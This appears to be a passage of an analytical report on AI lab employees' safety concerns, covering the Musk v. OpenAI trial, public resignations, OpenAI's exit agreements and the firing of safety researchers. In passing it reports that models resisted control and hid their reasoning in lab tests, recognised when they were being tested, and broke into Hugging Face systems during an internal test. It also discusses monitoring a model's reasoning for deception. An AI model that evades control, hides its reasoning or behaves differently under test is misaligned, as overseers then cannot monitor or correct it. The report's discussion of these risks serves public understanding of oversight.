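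Transformer found that four people known for their work on safety or policy appeared not to have signed the letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. All four had left the company by May 2024. Leike had called on the board to resign, so not signing didn't necessarily mean siding with the board. The article focuses on people who had left, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers signed and stayed.

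The letter did not mention training, so it was not a vote on the pace of AI development. It does show how badly an insider can misjudge his colleagues. Sutskever said under oath that he hadn't expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". If the chief scientist could be so wrong about a staff of several hundred, Mills's sources could also be wrong about what "many" of their colleagues believe at companies several times that size.

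### What the 2026 trial settled

Most of the sworn evidence is public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026.

SecurityWeek reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Questions about safety were relevant only if they helped to show whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The trial record is therefore much more useful for assessing Altman's honesty and the company's priorities than for assessing whether its models were dangerous. Musk owns a rival lab, xAI, and his lawyers had strong reason to present the witnesses most critical of OpenAI.

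One of those witnesses was Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI. Palisade Research also recorded her views on leaving the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, the team worried particularly about power becoming concentrated in a few companies. She testified that OpenAI was focused on research when she joined in 2021 and gradually shifted toward products. She left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, reports that under cross-examination she acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary. That weakens the idea that OpenAI could have remained a research laboratory, but it doesn't explain why the company disbanded the safety team.

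Musk's lawyers cited comments from eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. Murati said in taped testimony that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that on May 18 the jury took two hours to reject the claims because Musk had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to Scripps News. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not settle whether the witnesses' accusations against Altman are true.

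### How objections travel inside a lab

The evidence from OpenAI shows several ways to object before going public. Murati took her criticism to Altman. In a heading in his document, Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" in response to her feedback. The accusation was secondhand, and Sutskever had not checked it with the human resources executive who attended Murati's meetings with Altman, so it is weak evidence of what Altman did. It may explain why Sutskever took his own complaint to the independent directors.

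The deployment safety board offered a more formal check, but its job was to review models before release, so an employee who thought the next training run was itself dangerous would have needed another channel. Murati's testimony also suggests that a review can only help if executives tell the truth about which models need one.

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Holmes wrote in The Information that a reorganisation of the safety researchers at the same time appeared to put more power directly under Altman. Altman was also one of the committee's first members, which made it awkward to bring the committee a complaint about him.

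A law firm investigated Altman's removal for the new board, which reappointed him as a director in March 2024 after the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Those with the most to lose may therefore have kept quiet, which makes the firm's conclusion less reassuring.

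There is less public evidence about the other labs. Alex Turner privately lobbied at Google about a military contract, not about whether to stop training. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian summary of an Axios column, reports that the odds of AI destroying humanity had become a familiar subject of argument among staff at Google, OpenAI and Meta. So people at Google and Meta were arguing about the danger well before the events of 2026, but the summary does not include what they wanted their employers to do.

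No detailed account of a similar argument inside xAI appears to be public. Its staff may have few doubts, or those with doubts may leave or keep quiet. OpenAI is unusual because a failed dismissal and a lawsuit exposed its private messages. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would know far less about Sutskever's document, and the 2023 crisis might look like a sudden decision by a few directors.

### Comparing anonymous and sworn evidence

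Mills's anonymous sources have the advantage of describing recent models and the question of whether to train more, whereas most of the testimony from Musk's lawsuit concerns events in 2023 or earlier, at one company. The testimony is stronger evidence that specific disagreements took place, because the witnesses gave their names, faced penalties for lying and answered questions from opposing lawyers. Campbell's admission about funding, for example, came out in cross-examination.

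Testifying under oath adds less credibility when a witness repeats what a colleague told him. Sutskever's testimony is good evidence of what he believed and why he wanted Altman gone, but Murati's is better evidence of what Altman told her, because she was there. The difference between firsthand and secondhand accounts also matters for Mills's two dozen sources. Their number makes outright invention unlikely, but if most of them heard about the tests from the same few researchers, they add little to what those researchers could have reported alone.

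Readers can also judge a witness's motives better when they know who the witness is. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had reasons to go easy on it, which makes his criticism more believable. Nobody outside Axios can judge the motives of Mills's sources, who may be risking valuable shares or may want to influence a dispute over their own team's budget.

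The most important claims should be checkable without exposing anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI must have records of the tests in which, according to the sources, their models resisted control or hid their reasoning. A congressional committee or an outside evaluator with access to those records could count the failures and see how serious they were. Someone would still have to ask employees to learn how many want training to stop.

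## Resignations and the reasons given

Unlike Mills's anonymous sources, people who resign in public give their name and job, and usually a reason. Their statements are like medical case reports, which each describe one patient in detail. A case report can reveal a side effect nobody had noticed, but it can't show how common the effect is, because doctors don't write reports on patients who had no side effects.

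### From the founders of Anthropic to the departures of 2024

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff, including Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write that the founders of both labs feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI and claimed that their own lab could be trusted with it. In their view, market incentives then turned each lab into the kind of corporation its founders had feared.

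The founders of Anthropic objected to how others were building AI and went on building it themselves. A careful new lab may set a good example, but it is also another competitor that must agree to any joint pause. If each of four rivals pauses with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them pause is 0.41. With a fifth rival, it falls to 0.33.

The next large group of departures came after Altman's return in late 2023. By mid-May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired two of them. Of the six who resigned, Transformer reported a safety reason for only two, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo.

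Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI closed the team that same week and moved its work into other research groups. Leike urged his former colleagues to make OpenAI a "safety-first AGI company", which would still build AGI. He soon went to work on alignment at Anthropic.

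Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. He didn't ask for a pause in that statement, but the forecasting group he now leads wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. His view may have hardened after he left, or he may have said less than he thought at the time.

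William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, had resigned in February. Transformer gives no reason for his departure. He later set out his concerns in testimony to the US Senate.

Departures continued that summer, and Fortune (2024) lists eight more, including that of the co-founder John Schulman. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned after more than six years and said that neither the company nor the world was ready, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Fortune (2025) reported in January on the departure of Steven Adler, a safety researcher who thought the labs were taking a very risky gamble with AGI. Most of these statements express distrust of OpenAI's priorities, but none calls for a stop to training.

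### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X on September 8, 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Most people who had left because of safety concerns worked on safety or policy, whereas his job was to make models more capable. The thread had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026).

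He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. He found the company's safety efforts sincere but came to believe that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the industry slows down together.

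Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, for different reasons. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes most of the thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he said, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called entering that race a "hubristic gamble" and said it should not be launched from a private company's Slack, its internal chat program.

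The charge against Anthropic could be true even if no one there is careless or greedy, unlike Schneier and Sanders's complaint about market incentives. If several labs each sincerely think they are the only careful one, each has a reason to race the others. Coxon told Axios that inside the company he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

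In the most widely shared passage, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but admit their fear in private. He later told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" and expected the next year or two to decide the fate of humanity.

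He made more cautious claims about current models, telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction." He thought the worst they could do was hack into something and cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The absence of a disaster so far is therefore not evidence against him, but his main claim is a forecast, not something he observed during his three years in the labs.

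Some of his claims are firsthand. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says that models know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that this has become "a daily fact of working with these AIs". This agrees with the findings of Astra's outside testers. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but he disclosed no hidden incident or broken rule.

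Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger, which is only partly fair. In the thread, Coxon asked for more coordination between labs and said that preventing a global race might take costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). This went further than the July open letter he had signed six weeks earlier, which asked only for the means to slow down later. But he offered the ban only as an example, and didn't say how long it should last, who would enforce it or whether Anthropic should stop if nobody else did.

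He also asked the colleagues he was leaving behind whether they wanted to start a reinforcement learning run for a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway. At first he had only meant to leave, but he later decided that his resignation could be useful. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to give his voice an audience that a researcher who had been there four months would never have had inside the company.

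Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Shares there do not vest until an employee has stayed six months, so he lost all his Anthropic equity, though he kept his OpenAI equity. He could have stayed two more months, collected the shares, and then published the same thread, so his timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. His short stay also limits what he could know about Anthropic.

Lichtenberg (2026) notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. He attributes the greater attention to this resignation to its reach and to political conditions. By September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the coming midterm elections, and the resignation was more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development part of its identity. The number of views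 measures public interest, but it is weak evidence of how many of the departing employee's colleagues agreed with him.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

A few colleagues gave their own views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one (NDTV, 2026). Like Coxon, he said that current models do not threaten extinction.

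Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models more capable than they are), wrote in a personal capacity that the thread was very worth reading. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said they carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers.

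These replies made Coxon's report of private talk much stronger, because two current employees with relevant jobs confirmed under their own names that the belief exists. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) rightly gave Hubinger's admission about the missing plan as much prominence as the resignation, since the plan concerns his own field and he is one of the people who would know if it existed.

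Their agreement has limits that headlines tended to omit. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best. Neither of the quoted replies supports a ban on improving capabilities. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean a 4 to 5 percent chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may expect most of the risk to come early or late, so his figure for 2030 could be well above or below that.

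Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Some of the staff who spoke to Mills in November said nearly the opposite, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks may have meant senior researchers, while Mills's sources may have meant the people who approve launches. Or the same executives may be very concerned and still make decisions that look complacent to their staff. A survey that recorded seniority could show whether more senior employees are more concerned.

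### Alex Turner and the threat to leave

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. In his own essay, he writes that he resigned because Google sold AI to the military without restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying", although NDTV described his departure post as a warning about increasingly capable AI. After leaving, he publicly backed Coxon, writing that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone and adding, "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that."

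The campaign behind that resignation began in January, when officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed two people and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. It widened when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Turner collected about 250 signatures for a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules.

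Turner based his plan on the judgment that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, since a few stars who are hard to replace drive its AI teams. He thought ten such people might be enough, or Dean alone. He also thought a larger group could break apart more easily, because management could offer some members retention bonuses and nobody would know how firmly the others meant to leave. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner hoped he would threaten to resign over the deal. Turner infers that Dean never did, because the final contract had no binding limits, but he can't know this. He also warns that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations.

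Dean, one of the few people whose exit might have changed the contract, left Google in August, a few months after it was signed. He and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so he left on good terms.

Turner's objection was partly about AI safety. Google receives nothing back from a model on a classified military network, and Turner doubts that the military will have staff trained to check the model's written reasoning for deception. A deceptive model would then have weak supervision and access to powerful people and systems. A developer could accept this argument against classified military deployment and still keep training models.

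He also says he would probably have stayed only a few more months even if Google had refused the deal, because he had begun to think he could do better safety work elsewhere. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

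### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned around the start of October 2026. Over three and a half years, he had overseen the reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. He explained his decision in an October 3 essay for The Atlantic, admitting that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay at length.

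Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they appear. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his argument that this method makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Learning from mistakes works well as long as each mistake is small enough to recover from. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing, "The time for trial and error is over." He wants AI developers to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

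One of his main examples, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during an internal test, so a slower release schedule would not have prevented it. But it does fit his broader complaint about a culture of starting from optimism and fixing problems afterwards.

Robinson called for AI companies to draw more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also said that before anyone builds systems "significantly more capable than the ones we have today", researchers need new science to ensure that the models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. This second condition amounts to a conditional pause, though he didn't use the word "pause". Hubinger's reply suggests that the science doesn't exist yet. If so, a company that accepted the condition would have to stop at roughly the present level of capability.

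OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson and his former employer state almost the same principle, but they disagree about whether OpenAI can tell when it has reached the limit. His doubt deserves more weight than a general complaint about speed because he had spent years documenting how the company decides this.

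He did not think regulation alone would solve the problem. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as wanting to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". But he said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, so it is a little unclear who he thought could change the culture.

### Who asked for a halt

The reasons for other departures in 2026 varied. In February, Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a farewell letter that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He left to work on poetry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned amid the company's deal with the Pentagon and expressed "deep respect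 for Sam and the team", Gizmodo reported.

The last column of the table records what each person asked for when leaving, since several took up other positions later.

| Date | Company | Person and job | Stated reason or concern | Asked for a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | OpenAI | Dario Amodei, research leader, and colleagues | How large companies would steer AI | No |
| Feb 2024 | OpenAI | William Saunders, alignment researcher | None reported at the time | None reported |
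| Apr 2024 | OpenAI | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Lost confidence in the company's conduct near AGI | No |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment | Products came before safety | No |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | Neither OpenAI nor the world is ready | No |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Steven Adler, safety researcher | Labs are taking a risky gamble | No |
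| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Hard to let values govern actions | No |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Caitlin Kalinowski, robotics leader | Pentagon deal | No |
| Jun 2026 | Google DeepMind | Alex Turner, research scientist | Pentagon deal | No |
| Mid-2026 | Google | René Mayrhofer, Android security director | Pentagon deal | No |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher | Race to superintelligence | Suggested a temporary ban |
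| Around Oct 1, 2026 | OpenAI | David Robinson, head of safety reports | Culture of trial and error | In effect, until new science exists |
| Oct 2026 | Google DeepMind | Sofia Liguori, research engineer | Military contracts | No |

Seven people left in 2026, four of whom objected to military work. Only two, Coxon and Robinson, questioned further training and asked for anything like a halt, both in the autumn after the Hugging Face break-in. It would therefore be misleading to describe all seven as staff fleeing dangerous AI.

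### The departures nobody explains

The table lists only people who wanted to be heard or whom reporters noticed. If one in twenty of the roughly 10,000 people at OpenAI and Anthropic left in a year, a hypothetical rate, there would be 500 departures. The table has four from those two companies in 2026, which is less than 1 percent of that number. A hundred of the others might have left over safety without telling anyone, or none might have.

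Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but the public learned this only when he resigned from Anthropic. Until then, his move looked like any other in a busy market for talent. In June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, went to Anthropic, and David Silver, a lead researcher on the game-playing system AlphaGo, had already left to found a start-up, according to The Decoder. Turner writes that people who leave one top lab often join another and usually get a huge bonus for it.

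A move to a rival is weak evidence that someone wants AI development to stop. Leike went to Anthropic, which also trains frontier models, so his move shows that he preferred one company's way of building AI to another's. An employee who wanted no one to build it would have had to leave the field. Turner did leave, at least for a while, but because of a contract.

In December 2023, ten people in research or policy roles at OpenAI signed a post announcing grants for Superalignment research. By May 2024, only three of them still worked there, according to Transformer, and that August Fortune listed one of the three, Collin Burns, among those who had left. The loss of eight of the ten in about eight months suggests that something had gone wrong with the programme, even though most of them gave no public reason. It doesn't show whether they objected to the company's speed, its treatment of their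 team or its chief executive.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, a charge Phuong answered in Palisade's series. The same charge can be made against resignations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned, so on this view a viral claim that its next models might end the world could have helped raise the share price.

Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote in the thread that his warning was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", since he had left before any of his equity vested. This is a good answer for Anthropic but a less complete one for OpenAI, whose shares he still holds. However, someone hoping to raise the value of those shares would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of failing to grasp the stakes and then suggest a ban on improving its product.

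Hubinger and Marks are harder to judge, because they still work at Anthropic and presumably have a financial interest in it. Yet Hubinger said that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Anthropic later told investors that it was confident its safety work would keep the risk manageable. A marketing department would try to prevent a senior employee from publicly casting doubt on that assurance.

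People who resign may also want attention for themselves, since a viral resignation can lead to interviews, donations or a book. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. That is a reason to check his claims, and many can be checked. The 12 safety reports he oversaw are public, so anyone can compare what OpenAI wrote about each model before its launch with what the model did afterwards.

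Fully answering the marketing charge would show only that these people believe what they say. Coxon gave up money and Turner gave up a job, but both may still be wrong about how dangerous the technology is. Their sincerity matters more for the narrower claim that started the argument, that people inside the labs fear what they are building, because a sincere insider is the best available source on at least their own fears.

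## Dismissals and exit contracts

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. This gave them a financial reason not to explain why they left. OpenAI dropped the threat once it became public. The company has also been accused of dismissing safety researchers for speaking too freely. In April 2024 and October 2026, it fired researchers who had worked on safety over their alleged mishandling of confidential information. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

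### How OpenAI tied silence to equity

Someone who resigns normally loses only the equity that hasn't vested. OpenAI's exit papers also put at risk the vested part, which already belonged to the employee:

1. A researcher earned equity as part of their pay, under terms that let the company cancel it in some circumstances.
2. When the researcher left, OpenAI presented an exit agreement. Its non-disparagement clause barred the signer from criticising the company, with no end date, and a confidentiality clause barred the signer from revealing that the agreement existed.
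3. A researcher who refused to sign could lose the vested equity.
4. A researcher who signed and later criticised OpenAI could lose it too.

Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, where a company offers a departing employee extra money in return for a promise not to criticize it. An employee who refuses is no worse off than before. Under OpenAI's version, employees who refused risked losing pay they had already earned, which could be worth more than everything else they owned.

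Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. That is a lot of money to risk for the right to publish a critical post, so it is understandable that others would sign.

The clause's secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract. Transformer counted the safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI and reported a safety reason for only two of the six who had resigned. The count dates from the week the agreements came to light, so some of the other four may have been barred from speaking, though one of the four, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, said he was under no such obligation.

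OpenAI conceded that its exit papers mentioned the possible cancellation of equity and said it was changing them. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, a threat of this size can work without the company carrying it out. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause bound both sides.

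Under those terms, Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had been prepared to lose. Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he accused the company in September 2026 of failing to grasp the stakes, so the old threat of losing it evidently didn't deter him. But current and former staff still have a duty to keep the company's secrets, and OpenAI has based its recent dismissals on that duty.

### The dismissals of April 2024

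OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, it was not clear what information was involved. Both had worked on the Superalignment team, though Izmailov had since moved to research on reasoning. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier.

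Aschenbrenner told his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him explicitly that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *OpenAI #8*, that he had seen no denial of this account.

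Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was an internal brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. He considered it benign, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute is over whether the document was sensitive and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never gone to the board.

Proof that a researcher broke a rule doesn't settle why the company fired him, because the violation can be a pretext if the company would have overlooked it in someone less troublesome. Aschenbrenner's complaint to the board was also about the theft of models, and he wasn't asking OpenAI to stop training them.

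### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were among OpenAI's better-known safety researchers. Korbak studied why people were losing the ability to follow the reasoning of the company's newest models, and was the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, who had helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same problem and also took part in the investigation. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before co-leading OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

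All three researchers had spoken out publicly, and Mowshowitz reprints some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

The events leading to their dismissal began with an argument about model design. Models that do more of their reasoning internally may be more capable but harder to monitor. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included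 the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak was messaging him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app. The extent of METR's access was already causing friction. OpenAI says its vice-president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups away from its intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not see enough.

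On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry that companies might race towards models nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team told Balesni that it suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

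The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to October 1. It also reports that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a sensitive meeting room at OpenAI, which may help explain why the security team was nervous. Greenblatt, who has since become a METR employee, denies that he gave The Information anything confidential. The three researchers deny that they were The Information's source and say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

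### The two accounts of each dismissal

OpenAI has mostly accused the three as a group. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The table adds the details either side has given about each person.

| | What OpenAI has alleged | What the researcher says | What remains undisclosed |
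|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | He mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal. | Managers told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. They gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job. | Which messages broke which rule |
| **Balesni** | He mishandled sensitive information. Leaders also cited disappearing messages, he says. | Managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says he removed sensitive details and kept his superiors informed. | Whether anything he shared was secret |
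| **Wang** | She mishandled sensitive information. The company had no problem with her access to an executive's inbox in itself. | Managers told her the reason was that she repeatedly accessed the executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. | What she did, beyond having access, that broke a rule |

Korbak did use Signal, and Wang did open an email meant for someone else. The disagreement is over whether a clear rule forbade what they did and whether the company would have fired other employees for it.

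The public explanation leaves it unclear why OpenAI fired Wang. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work and says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before the incident. The department didn't, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, according to Financial Express. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, its objection must be to how she used it, but she says she told nobody else what the email said. Either the company knows of something more serious or it fired her for a mistake that its own IT department had made likely.

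The disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want a chat to delete itself, but so would someone worried about hackers. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Balesni has raised a third possibility, that the firings resulted from a badly run investigation, with no leak and no intent to punish safety work. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him would prefer this explanation, in which paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer made the investigation worse. But he found it hard not to become cynical when OpenAI had said nothing that made sense. In a post on X quoted by the Associated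 Press, he said he believed the company had fired the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

### The letter of October 8 and OpenAI's reply

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. They also denied a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at the company had ever raised it with them.

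The letter ends with three recommendations. The first is that OpenAI keep the promise Altman made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR.

The second is about monitorability. The researchers wrote that companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they depend on reading a model's reasoning to keep it safe. This is a much narrower demand than a pause, since a company could train a larger model if people could still follow its reasoning. But it could be very restrictive if the most promising new designs are also the most opaque. The letter doesn't ask OpenAI to stop training, although Wang said in a separate statement that her "overriding concern" was that AI development is moving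 too fast.

The third is that the company publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and clearly explain how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI answered on October 9 with a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. They also said that the company keeps employment matters private, and that it has not fired and does not fire employees for raising concerns. Two days earlier, a research leader had told staff that the company strongly agreed with the three recommendations.

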